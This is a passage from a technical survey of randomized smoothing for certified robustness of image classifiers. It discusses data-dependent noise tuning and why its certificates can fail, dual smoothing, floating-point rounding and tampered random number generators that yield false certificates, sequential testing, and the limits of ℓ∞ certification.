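In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) try to find the noise level σ that gives each image the largest certified radius. In the formula for the radius, a larger σ increases the factor in front but usually narrows the gap between the two leading classes, so the best value differs from image to image. They write each noisy copy as x + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and compute how the radius changes with σ. They start from the noise level used to train the network, move σ a small step in the direction that increases the radius, and repeat. Most of their tests use a single noisy copy per step. They then compute the radius at the final σ using the ordinary procedure with 100,000 copies.

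Tuning changed the noise level from the fixed 0.5 to 0.368 for one example image, and from 0.25 to 0.423 for another. Without retraining, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for a network trained on noisy images rose from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. Networks trained with two stronger methods gained 2.8 to 8.7 points.

Insta-RS, a 2021 method that Súkeník and colleagues describe, searches from several starting points instead of following a gradient. Each search changes σ² in equal steps until the estimated radius stops growing, using 500 noisy copies per estimate. *ANCER* (2021) gives every pixel its own noise level, so the certified region becomes an ellipsoid. It maximises the ellipsoid's volume while keeping its shortest half-axis at least as long as the best radius with the same noise level for every pixel. It then passes the chosen levels to Cohen and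 colleagues' certification procedure.

### The missing step in the proof

Súkeník and colleagues object that these methods apply the smoothing theorem to a system it does not cover. Their objection has four steps:

1. A certificate at x claims that the deployed system gives the same answer at every input x' closer to x than R.
2. The theorem proves this for a classifier that adds noise of the same level, σ(x), at both points.
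3. The deployed system receives only x'. It does not know x, so it tunes the noise to x' and uses σ(x').
4. If σ(x') differs from σ(x), the answer at x' comes from a different smoothed classifier, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

They support this with a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier returns class 1 inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), more noise hardly changes the vote, so the radius keeps growing with σ, limited only by the number of tuning steps. At σ = 20, about one noisy copy in 18,000 lands in the disc, and the formula gives a radius of about 77 for class 0.

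That radius includes the origin. If the system also used σ = 20 at the origin, only about 0.1% of the copies would land in the disc and the answer would be class 0. But tuning at the origin starts from σ = 0.25, where over 99.9% of the copies land in the disc and a smaller σ gives a larger radius. The system therefore lowers σ and answers class 1, so the certificate at (50, 0) is false even though every calculation behind it is correct.

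### How far the noise level may vary

A certificate might still hold if σ(x') were close enough to σ(x). Súkeník and colleagues worked out how close by repeating the worst-case argument behind the theorem with two noise levels, σ₀ at x and σ₁ at x' = x + δ.

With equal levels, the squared terms in the two Gaussian densities cancel, which makes the worst classifier's boundary flat. With unequal levels they no longer cancel, and the boundary becomes a sphere. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the worst classifier gives the rival class a ball centred at

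x + δ · σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²),

which lies beyond x' on the line from x. If σ₁ is larger, the rival class gets everything outside a ball, whose centre lies on the other side of x. The share of votes in such a ball has no simple formula, but a standard distribution, the non-central chi-squared, gives it numerically.

In high dimensions this is a severe restriction, even when the attacker changes nothing and x' equals x. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise added to it has a length of about σ√3072, or 55.4σ, which varies by only about 0.7σ from copy to copy. Suppose the rival class occupies a ball of radius 53.25σ around x. At noise level σ, only 0.1% of the copies land in the ball, so p_A is 0.999. Reducing the noise level by less than 5%, to 0.953σ, lowers the typical length to 52.8σ, so about three quarters of the copies land in the ball and the vote reverses.

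Súkeník and colleagues give the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ at which any certificate is possible:

| Dataset | Values per image | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

These limits are slightly generous because they come from an inequality. In the example with the ball, the vote already tips at a ratio of about 0.961. The limits also apply at distance zero, and a useful radius requires the two levels to be closer still. With p_A = 0.999 and σ = 0.5 everywhere, the ordinary certificate on CIFAR-10 has a radius of about 1.55. If σ varies, a first condition for even a radius of 1 is that no input within that distance uses a level below about 0.477. On ImageNet the limit would be 0.497.

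The tuning methods do not guarantee that σ stays this steady. When each step uses one random noisy copy of the image, two runs on the same image can end at different noise levels. Insta-RS changes σ in discrete steps, and at its largest step size neighbouring levels differ by at least 3%, which is enough to rule out a certificate on ImageNet.

The analysis does not show that real networks fail in this way. A classifier whose answer depends on the length of the noise is unusual. Súkeník and colleagues argue that the tuned noise levels are unlikely to be steady enough between neighbouring inputs, but they do not measure how much the levels vary. Many of the published radii may be true of those networks, but they do not follow from the vote shares for every possible base classifier, as a certificate requires.

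### A memory of earlier answers

In a later version of their paper, Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem themselves and add a memory. The system stores every input it has answered, with the answer and the certified ball around the input. When a new input arrives, the system computes its answer and ball as before and compares them with the stored ones:

- If the new input lies inside a stored ball with a different answer, the system returns the stored answer and shrinks the new ball to fit inside the stored one.
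- If the new input lies outside but the two balls overlap and the answers differ, the system shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap.
- If the answers agree, nothing changes.

Two overlapping balls can then never have different answers. Alfarra and colleagues found no conflict in any of their experiments, so the reported radii are exactly those of the original formula.

The answers now depend on the order of the queries, as the disc example shows. If (50, 0) arrives first, the system stores a ball of radius 77 with class 0, and the origin later gets class 0 as well. If the origin arrives first, it gets class 1 and a ball of radius just under 1. The ball around (50, 0) then shrinks to about 49.

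The order in which inputs arrive matters most under attack. Suppose an attacker alters a picture x into x' and submits x' before the system has seen x. The memory holds nothing nearby, so the system tunes the noise to x' and may answer wrongly. It then stores a ball around x'. If x arrives later and falls inside that ball, the system gives the same answer, even if it was wrong. An ordinary certificate for x would have covered x' whichever came first.

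The memory guarantees that after the system has answered x, it will give the same answer to any later input in the stored ball, as long as it keeps the same memory. Súkeník and colleagues point out that two phones running the same classifier would need to synchronise their memories, or an input that one phone has certified might have an adversarial example on the other. The system also has to keep every past input.

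Their most damaging criticism is that the memory would make any radius valid in this sense. One could give every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5 without looking at the votes. The 10,000 test images are so far apart that the balls would probably never overlap, and this meaningless method would beat every published one. The absence of conflicts in Alfarra and colleagues' experiments is therefore weak evidence for their radii, since an attacker deliberately chooses an input close to the original, while test images are far apart by chance.

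### A valid rule with small gains

Súkeník and colleagues also propose a method whose proof holds. It limits how quickly the noise level may change:

|log σ(x) − log σ(x')| ≤ r · ‖x − x'‖.

At distance a from x, the noise level must then lie between σ(x)e^(−ra) and σ(x)e^(ra). They prove that checking these two extremes is enough, because every level in between is easier to certify. The certified radius is the largest distance at which the rival class gets less than half the votes at both extremes, even under the worst-case classifier.

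Their noise level for an image x depends on the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images. Images in crowded regions get less noise, on the assumption that these regions tend to lie near class boundaries. The rule uses the training images but requires no training. With r = 0.01, the noise changes by at most about 1% over a distance of 1, which is within the limit for CIFAR-10. An image's average distance to its neighbours must be 10 units greater for it to get about 10% more noise.

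The gains are correspondingly small. On CIFAR-10, the method certified more images than fixed noise when the base level was 0.12 or 0.25, mainly by softening the sudden drop at the largest certifiable radius. At 0.5 it was generally worse. Neither clean accuracy nor the inequality between classes changed significantly. For a given σ(x) and vote share, the certified radius never exceeds the one fixed noise would give, so the method can gain only by choosing better noise levels.

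The method raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% on an 18-dimensional artificial problem designed to suit it, but did not help in 400 dimensions. Numerical errors in the chi-squared calculations prevented the researchers from using it on ImageNet.

### Different noise for each pixel

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, return to the idea of giving each pixel i its own noise level σ_i, and also allow a fixed offset μ_i. If these settings are the same for every image, the proof is simple. Dividing each pixel by its noise level turns the unequal noise into ordinary noise, and the smoothing theorem applies to the rescaled problem. With standard Gaussian noise before scaling, the certificate covers every change δ for which

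√(Σ (δ_i/σ_i)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The certified region is an ellipsoid. An attacker can perturb the input along the ellipsoid's shortest axis, so the certified radius in the usual sense is only min(σ_i) · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Two of the three designs by Hong and colleagues meet the condition. One uses a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image than at the edges, and the other learns a single pattern for the whole dataset. Measured by the usual radius, the fixed pattern did harm on CIFAR-10 and helped slightly elsewhere, while the learned pattern helped modestly. Both looked better when Hong and colleagues measured the ellipsoid by the geometric mean of its half-axes, which counts robustness in directions an attacker can avoid.

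The headline results come from the third design, in which a small network generates the noise levels and offsets for each image. Its reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.25 is 65%, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On ImageNet at radius 2.0, the reported figures are 50% and 44%.

Hong and colleagues correctly describe the flaw in earlier methods, and argue that theirs avoids it because the settings depend only on the clean image and stay fixed for every altered version of it. Their theorem holds for a classifier whose settings are frozen at σ(x) and μ(x). But a deployed system that receives the altered image x' has no clean image from which to compute those settings. The paper's prediction procedure generates them from whatever input it receives, so step 3 of the objection applies here too. They present removing the memory as an advantage, but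 the earlier methods' limited guarantee depended on that memory.

The offsets widen the gap because they do not enter the formula for the radius. In the extreme case, the generator could classify the image itself and return an offset that makes almost any input look like that class. The frozen classifier would then be extremely robust, but an attacker who fooled the generator could still change the system's answer. Hong and colleagues observe large offsets and explain them as compensation for the heavy noise. The 65% is therefore not a certified accuracy for the system that would run. None of the designs is training-free as tested either, since the researchers trained the classifiers with the noise.

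### Certifying the choice of noise level

The dual randomized smoothing of Sun and colleagues closes the gap by proving that the system would choose the same σ at every nearby input. The system picks σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, in two stages:

1. A first smoothed classifier, which always uses noise of level 1.0, treats the noise levels on the list as its classes and votes for one of them. The ordinary theorem gives a radius R_σ within which this choice cannot change.
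2. A second smoothed classifier labels the image using the chosen σ. The ordinary theorem gives a radius R_c within which the label cannot change at that noise level.

For any input closer to x than both R_σ and R_c, the system chooses the same σ and gives the same label, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two. The noise level is constant inside the certified ball, so it can jump by a factor of two or four elsewhere without conflicting with Súkeník and colleagues' limits. An image close to the border between two noise levels has a small R_σ and therefore a small certified radius.

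Each stage may fail by chance, and the two error probabilities add up. Sun and colleagues allow 0.0005 for each to keep the usual total of 0.001. This barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877 with a 99% vote share and 100,000 copies at σ = 1.0. They also checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

They tested the method with the diffusion model and classifier that Carlini and colleagues had used on ImageNet.

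| ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5, unchanged classifier | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0, unchanged classifier | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing, unchanged classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

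At every radius in the table, one of the fixed noise levels does better than dual smoothing, even after fine-tuning. The same is true of the unchanged classifier on CIFAR-10, where σ = 0.5 gives 49.5% at radius 0.5 and 28.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 41.3% and 19.9% for dual smoothing. A perfect choice of σ would match or beat every fixed level at every radius, so the shortfall comes from poor choices in the first stage and from small values of R_σ. Dual smoothing does let a single system certify some images at large radii while losing less accuracy at small radii than σ = 1.0 does, but a fixed level is better for someone who knows which radius matters.

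Dual smoothing also gives up the main attraction of the original idea, which is that it needs no training. The classifier can stay unchanged, but the network that chooses the noise level must be trained on labels that come from certifying the training images at every level on the list. On ImageNet, producing these labels took 128 graphics processors about 42 hours. After training, each certificate on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies takes 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

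## Whether certificates hold on real computers

Sun and colleagues used a program to check their proofs for dual smoothing, but even a correct proof describes an ideal classifier. The smoothing theorem assumes exact numbers, random Gaussian noise and independent votes. A computer rounds its numbers and calculates its noise from a deterministic formula, so the program that issues certificates only approximates the classifier in the theorem.

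### How floating-point addition loses digits

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation. A single-precision number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits, enough for about seven significant decimal digits. To add two numbers, the processor lines them up at the larger exponent, adds them and rounds the result, which discards the lowest digits of the smaller number.

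Suppose a computer keeps four significant decimal digits. The sum of 0.8235 and 0.01234 is 0.83584, which it rounds to 0.8358. Adding 0.01233 instead gives the same result. The computer also can't reach some numbers, such as 0.01234, by adding something to 0.8235. It would have to add −0.81116, which has five digits, and the nearest four-digit numbers, −0.8112 and −0.8111, give 0.0123 and 0.0124.

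### A one-line classifier with a false certificate

Voráček and Hein used these gaps to build a classifier for single numbers. It returns 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise. With exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On a computer, it roughly detects whether x could be the result of adding noise to a.

The four-digit computer shows how. Let a be 0.8235 and the noise 0.01234.

- Starting from a, the noisy input is 0.8358. Subtracting a gives 0.0123, and adding a back gives 0.8358 again, so the classifier returns 1.
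- Starting from 0, the noisy input is 0.01234. Subtracting a gives −0.8112 after rounding, and adding a back gives 0.0123, so the classifier returns 0.

In the actual test, a was 210/255, or about 0.82, and σ was 0.5. Nearly all of the 100,000 noisy copies of a received class 1, which gave a certified radius of 1.26 under a simple, cautious bound on the vote share. The usual Clopper-Pearson bound gives 1.9. The point 0 is about 0.82 from a, well inside the certified radius, but only 46% of its noisy copies received class 1, so the smoothed answer there is class 0. Sampling error can't explain this, because with 100,000 votes a share of 46% is about 25 standard errors below one half.

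The theorem fails here because it relies on overlap between the noisy copies of nearby inputs. The votes at one input are evidence about another only because the same noisy copy could have come from either. Rounding removes little of this overlap for a single pixel. Voráček and Hein found that at σ = 1, all but the darkest pixel values have another value within 2/255 that could have produced at most 99% of the same noisy results. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If half of them are bright enough, the chance that a noisy copy could also have come from an image with those values changed is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about one in five million, so 100,000 copies would probably include none that could.

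### Perfect certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The same test works on images. Voráček and Hein stored an image and accepted a noisy input only if every pixel value passed the test for that image. At σ = 1, practically all noisy copies of the stored image passed, which gives the maximum radius of 3.81. They then raised 512 randomly chosen values by one brightness step, a change of length 0.09. After that, at most 20% of the noisy copies passed for every image in the CIFAR-10 test set.

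To get a classifier with false certificates on a whole test set, they divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and stored the first 500 test images from each group. The classifier follows two rules:

1. If the noisy input passes the test for a stored image, return that image's group.
2. Otherwise, look only at the first pixel value. Return one group if it is above half brightness and the other group if it is not.

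The ordinary procedure certifies all 1,000 images at radius 3, for a certified accuracy of 100%, yet each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The attacker lowers every value by one brightness step, except the first, which moves 240 steps towards the wrong group. The small changes stop the input from matching the stored image, and the large one then determines the answer. The whole change has length √(240² + 3,071)/255, or about 0.97.

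Voráček and Hein built these classifiers to get false certificates. Their trick is fragile and would probably fail if a program did some of its calculations in single precision and others in double.

### Drawing noisy pixels directly

An obvious repair is to round the noisy pixels coarsely, so that their low digits reveal nothing about the input. Voráček and Hein roughly estimate that this would protect about 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 copies in single precision but only 86% of ImageNet copies. In the rest, at least one pixel lies so close to a rounding boundary that the original error could still affect the result. Gaussian number generators also make rounding errors, so the sound procedure avoids both the generator and the floating-point addition.

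1. Restrict noisy pixels to multiples of 1/255 in a wide range, such as −6 to 7. This rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies.
2. Calculate in advance, to high precision, how often ideal Gaussian noise would shift a pixel by each whole number of brightness steps after rounding.
3. For each pixel, draw a random 64-bit integer and use it to look up a shift in this table.
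4. Add the shift to the pixel's brightness level. Both are whole numbers, which a computer adds exactly.

For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture, the chance that the limited length of the random integers affects even one pixel is below four in a million. The procedure can detect when this happens and count the affected copy's vote against the certificate. The only remaining assumption is a supply of fair coin tosses. Rounding inside the network does not invalidate the certificate, because the theorem holds for any base classifier, including the one the computer actually runs.

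For the one-line classifier, the sound procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, less than the distance of 0.82 to the adversarial example. The table shows the time per image on a V100 graphics processor.

| Dataset and number of copies | Ordinary procedure | Sound, same noise for all images | Sound, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 9.82 seconds | 9.87 seconds | 31.70 seconds |
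| ImageNet, 10,000 | 8.65 seconds | 8.67 seconds | 129 seconds |

The added computation is negligible only because the same noise is used for every image. Each certificate still has an error probability of at most 0.1%, but errors on different images are no longer independent. This is harmless on a fixed test set. In a deployed system, an attacker who learned the stored noise could choose an image to suit that noise, and the 0.1% limit would no longer apply to the system's answers.

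Voráček and Hein also compared the two procedures on ordinary networks that other researchers had trained for smoothing. In their main test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracies differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two images. The ImageNet results were similarly close. So rounding has probably not inflated published accuracies, although some ordinary certificates could still be false even when the totals nearly match.

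The tests did not include a diffusion model. The sound procedure works with any base classifier, so it could also generate the noisy images for Carlini and colleagues' 2022 method. Rounding to whole brightness steps should hardly affect the denoiser, since noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of about 64 steps.

To get a valid certificate for an input whose values are not whole brightness levels, the defender can round the values to a fine grid, certify the rounded input and subtract the distance between the original and rounded inputs from the certified radius. For an input with 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 1/1000, this distance is at most √3072/2000, or about 0.03.

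### Attacks on unmodified models

Cheating classifiers are not the only ones with false certificates. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found some for models that nobody had built to exploit rounding. Their simplest targets were linear classifiers, which return the sign of w·x + b. The exact distance from x to the boundary between the classes is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

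so no certificate should be easier to compute. But rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger than R, which leaves a thin shell of uncertified points inside the supposedly certified ball.

Ordinary attacks are too coarse to find these points. Jin and colleagues move in the shortest direction to the boundary, as far as the computed radius allows. They then try thousands of variations, shifting each component of the change to a neighbouring floating-point number, and look for one that alters the answer.

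Computing the length of the change also involves rounding, which may make it look too short. Jin and colleagues therefore use two threat models. In the weak one, an attack succeeds if the length computed by ordinary software is no greater than the certified radius. In the strong one, it succeeds if a guaranteed upper limit on the true length is no greater than that radius.

| Model | How it is certified | Success, weak threat model | Success, strong threat model |
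|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | exact formula | over 50% | about 5% |
| 45 linear classifiers for pairs of digits | exact formula | up to 23.2% | up to 0.16% |
| Digit network with 100 hidden units | integer-programming solver | 15.8% | not tested |
| Digit network with one hidden unit | β-CROWN, a network verifier | 2.6% | not tested |

The rate for random classifiers levels off near 50% because rounding is about as likely to make the radius too small as too large. The two network verifiers only confirm or reject a proposed radius, so Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example and then used the verifier to check a radius equal to the length of the change to the image. For the larger network, the verifier certified that radius for 1,531 of 9,671 images.

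The margins are usually tiny. In one published example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change had a length of 333.6087764918924. This disproves the certificate but hardly helps an attacker, who could almost certainly make a slightly longer change that the certificate doesn't cover.

Jin and colleagues conclude that subtracting a safety margin of even 0.1 from every radius would not make all certificates sound. With inputs in the billions and weights of a few billionths, the error in the computed radius grew to about 1,000.

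Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. The program rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up at every operation, so the exact result always lies between them. One third, for instance, becomes an interval from 0.333…3 to 0.333…4. The certifier then reports the lower limit of the radius. With this remedy, the attack on random linear classifiers failed every time under both threat models. They tested it only on linear classifiers.

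Computing the smoothing radius with interval arithmetic would not have caught the error with the one-line classifier, because the radius formula was correct and rounding had corrupted the votes fed into it.

Rounding can also produce certificates that are badly wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with two extremely small weights whose answer changes as the input passes through 0. An existing certifier calculated a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change and rounded it down to zero, which would mean that no change to the input could alter the answer. A certifier whose program had been proved correct gave a safe limit of about 7 × 10⁻¹².

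### A disputed attack on smoothing

Jin and colleagues also attacked a smoothed digit classifier and reported success on up to 21.1% of images. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this, and suspect that sampling error produced many of the successes. The attack tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and counted a wrong majority among as few as 100 noisy copies as a success, without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. With that many attempts, some wrong majorities are likely even if the certificate is true.

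The published figures support this objection. At σ = 7, the success rate fell from 21.1% with 100 copies to 4.8% with 10,000, and fell at the other three noise levels too. Sampling error shrinks as the number of copies grows, but rounding error does not. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the error probability that smoothing allows. Their result is therefore weak evidence that rounding breaks the certificates of ordinary smoothed classifiers.

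### Certifying on one machine and answering on another

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In double precision with downward rounding, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, but evaluating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 the same way gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders, and the order can change from one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. A supplier could use this to hide harmful behaviour that appears only on the customer's hardware. Every verifier they tested failed to detect such networks, including verifiers that handle rounding correctly. These verifiers prove properties of the network under exact arithmetic, but the customer runs it with rounding.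 Interval arithmetic has the same limitation, because the range it computes is guaranteed to contain the exact result but not every result that a different order of additions might produce. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) continues work on this gap between exact and rounded arithmetic.

Smoothing has one advantage here, because the certifier counts the running program's outputs and doesn't need to prove anything about its internal calculations. But those counts describe the program on the machine that ran it. If the deployed system uses different hardware or lower precision, the certifier should count the outputs on that system.

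### Random numbers that an attacker controls

A pseudo-random generator calculates each number from its internal state, so the starting value, or seed, determines the whole sequence. Voráček and Hein consider a cryptographically secure generator a reasonable substitute for true randomness, because no efficient test can reliably distinguish its output from real coin tosses. Machine-learning software usually uses generators designed for speed instead. The PyTorch library uses Philox, which is based on a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened to make it faster.

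Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied attackers who can alter the random number generator. They made small changes that left the noise lopsided or gave it the wrong spread. The classifier's votes then no longer measured what the theorem requires, so the certified radius could be too large.

They tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies each. The strongest version inflated the radius by at least half for 28% of the images whose predicted class stayed the same. This figure is more informative than the most extreme result, a radius 81 times the original. The largest possible radius with these settings is 0.80, so that original radius was at most about 0.01.

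Such an increase matters because attacks can succeed beyond the true certified radius. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed ImageNet classifier and found adversarial examples for 17% of images at 1.5 times that radius and for 53% at twice that radius.

The tampering was hard to detect with the usual tests. The US standards agency NIST publishes 15 tests for random-number generators. Three of the most useful have a recommended minimum input of only 100 bits, and the subtler versions of the tampering passed at that length. With a million bits, these tests detected every version, but the pass rate for the subtlest ones dropped clearly only above about 100,000 bits. A separate test for Gaussian noise missed one version that still inflated the radius by at least half for 7% of images.

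To do this, an attacker needs access to the generator, which is a strong assumption. Dahiya and colleagues point to a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency promoted a standard generator with a hidden weakness. The sound procedure of Voráček and Hein offers no protection, because its one assumption is that the coin tosses are fair. But when it uses one set of noise for a whole test set, a slower but secure generator adds little to the total time.

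### Looking at the votes more than once

Even a perfect generator leaves sampling error. The usual 0.1% limit on the error probability applies to one run of the certification procedure with a fixed number of copies. Someone who runs it ten times on the same image and keeps the largest radius raises the limit to almost 1%. Drawing more votes and repeating the test after it narrowly fails is also a mistake because, as Voráček explains, the first test has already used up the permitted error probability.

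One solution is to divide that probability among several tests planned in advance. In 2022, Horváth and colleagues proposed testing after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 votes, with a quarter of the total probability assigned to each test. This is valid, but it leaves hard images undecided after the last test and allows relatively little error in the early tests.

The confidence sequences that Voráček uses to stop certification early have no fixed last test, and there are two kinds. In the simpler one, the procedure tests each time the number of votes has doubled, and the k-th test may fail with probability

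α / (k(k + 1)).

The tests thus receive one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on of the total α. These shares never add up to more than α, however many tests there are.

The other is based on betting. For each possible true vote share p, a hypothetical gambler bets on every vote at odds that would be fair if p were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. If the gambler does so, the procedure rules out that value of p. The limit covers the whole game, so the procedure can check after every vote. The gambler bets according to the share of votes seen so far and places the same bets for all values of p, which makes the calculation fast.

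The table gives the average number of votes needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image reaches a given radius at σ = 1.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four planned tests | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Test at growing intervals | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

With a retrained network, the saving from betting was smaller, between 17% and 47%. All three methods keep the total error probability at 0.1%.

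The share of issued certificates that are false can be higher than that probability. If only 100 of 10,000 images get a certificate at a large radius, up to ten of those certificates could be false on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their published figures "approximate" certified accuracy. They derive a correction that accounts for possible false certificates and find that it makes a negligible difference when the error probability is small.

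Resubmitting an image can help an attacker, as it does against DiffPure. If each answer has a 0.1% error probability, 1,000 attempts on the same borderline image could have up to a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong answer, even inside the certified radius. A defender can reduce this risk by choosing a smaller error probability, but the classifier will then abstain more often or need more noisy copies.

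### Honest users and dishonest suppliers

Honest users of smoothing are most likely to go wrong by misusing the statistics. Choosing the best of several runs, or adding votes until an image passes, invalidates the stated error probability for any classifier. Rounding also leaves a gap in the ordinary proof, but nobody has convincingly shown that it caused a false smoothing certificate for a classifier that was not built to exploit it. Honest users of exact certificates for linear models do get false certificates, but the errors are usually too small to matter.

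The constructed classifiers matter when someone has a reason to cheat. Voráček and Hein imagine a company that must prove its model's robustness to a regulator and knows the test images. It could use a constructed classifier close to those images and an ordinary network everywhere else, so that the model works normally and receives excellent certificates. They compare this to the carmakers whose vehicles detected emissions tests. A regulator could prevent such cheating by running the sound procedure with its own random numbers.

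This question is more pressing for training-free defences, because their users rely on models that other people trained. The cheating classifier can be built entirely from standard network layers, so its design alone may not reveal the cheating. The sound procedure assumes nothing about the model. A user who runs it with trustworthy random numbers, on the same machine that will make the predictions, gets a valid certificate even if the model's supplier is dishonest. If an online service adds the noise and counts the votes itself, its customers have to trust the certificates it issues.

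## What a valid certificate leaves uncovered

If the smoothing theorem applies, the program is sound and the random numbers are fair, a certificate proves that no change shorter than its radius alters the smoothed classifier's answer. How much this protects depends on the size of the radius for a real picture and on whether the original answer was right.

### The radius in brightness steps

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If an attacker moves every value up or down by ε, the change has a Euclidean length of ε√d, or about 388ε. A certificate of radius R covers all such changes only if ε is smaller than R/√d. For the radius of 0.5 in the headline ImageNet result, the limit is

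0.5 / 388 × 255 ≈ 0.33

brightness steps, out of the 255 between black and white.

The values in a stored image can change only in whole steps. Changing every value by one step produces a change of length 1.52, three times the certified radius. An attacker can change about 16,000 values, or 11%, by one step each before leaving the certified region. People would not notice a one-step change, even to every value.

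When spread evenly, the same radius covers a larger change to each value on a small image, because √d is smaller (55 for CIFAR-10). The table shows Euclidean radii converted into steps per value and repeats the certified accuracies of the 2022 method.

| Euclidean radius | CIFAR-10, steps per value | CIFAR-10, certified accuracy | ImageNet, steps per value | ImageNet, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
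| 0.5 | 2.3 | 63.0% | 0.33 | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 32.1% | 0.66 | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 9.2 | – | 1.3 | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 13.8 | – | 2.0 | 13.1% |

Tests of empirical defences on ImageNet often let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 4 steps. A certificate needs a radius of about 6.1 to cover all such changes. With 10,000 votes, the largest certifiable radius is 3.20σ. σ would therefore have to be at least 1.9, nearly twice the range from black to white, and every vote would have to agree.

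### Noise of other shapes

Gaussian noise suits changes measured by Euclidean distance, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other threat models. In 2020, two groups independently showed that this is mostly not true for threat models that limit how much each pixel can change.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent from one value to the next. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up the noisy values and compares the sum with a threshold. If an attacker adds ε to each of the d values, the sum moves by dε. If the noise in each value has standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. The attack therefore moves the sum by ε√d/σ standard deviations,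 which grows with the size of the image. The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters, because a sum of many independent numbers is close to Gaussian.

For vote shares p_A and p_B, they show that independent noise cannot certify a per-value limit above

σ/(2√(2d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For an ImageNet image with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the formula limits the certified ℓ∞ radius to 2.3 pixel-intensity steps of 1/255. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing already certifies 0.76 steps, so a better distribution could increase the radius by a factor of three at most.

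Some noise distributions have a far lower certifiable limit. If the noise in each value is uniform between −b and b, the possible noisy copies of a picture fill a cube. Shifting the cube by ε along every axis leaves a fraction (1 − ε/2b)^d of it overlapping the original, and with d = 150,528 values this fraction is close to zero even for a very small ε. The certifiable limit falls in proportion to 1/d, to about 0.003 steps at σ = 0.5. Kumar and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10 that the shape of the noise at a fixed σ had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy, so a different shape would not let the defender raise σ without losing accuracy either.

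Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. (ℓ∞ is the mathematical name for a limit on the largest change to any single value.) They consider any noise that protects every base classifier against changes of up to ε per value, whenever the winning class leads the runner-up by more than δ in vote share. Such noise must look nearly the same after every permitted shift, or some classifier could detect the shift. The longest permitted shifts have a length of about ε√d, and at least d/2 of these long shifts are perpendicular to one another. The noise has to spread out along all of them, so its average variance per value must be at least

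ε² · d · (1 − δ) / (800 δ²).

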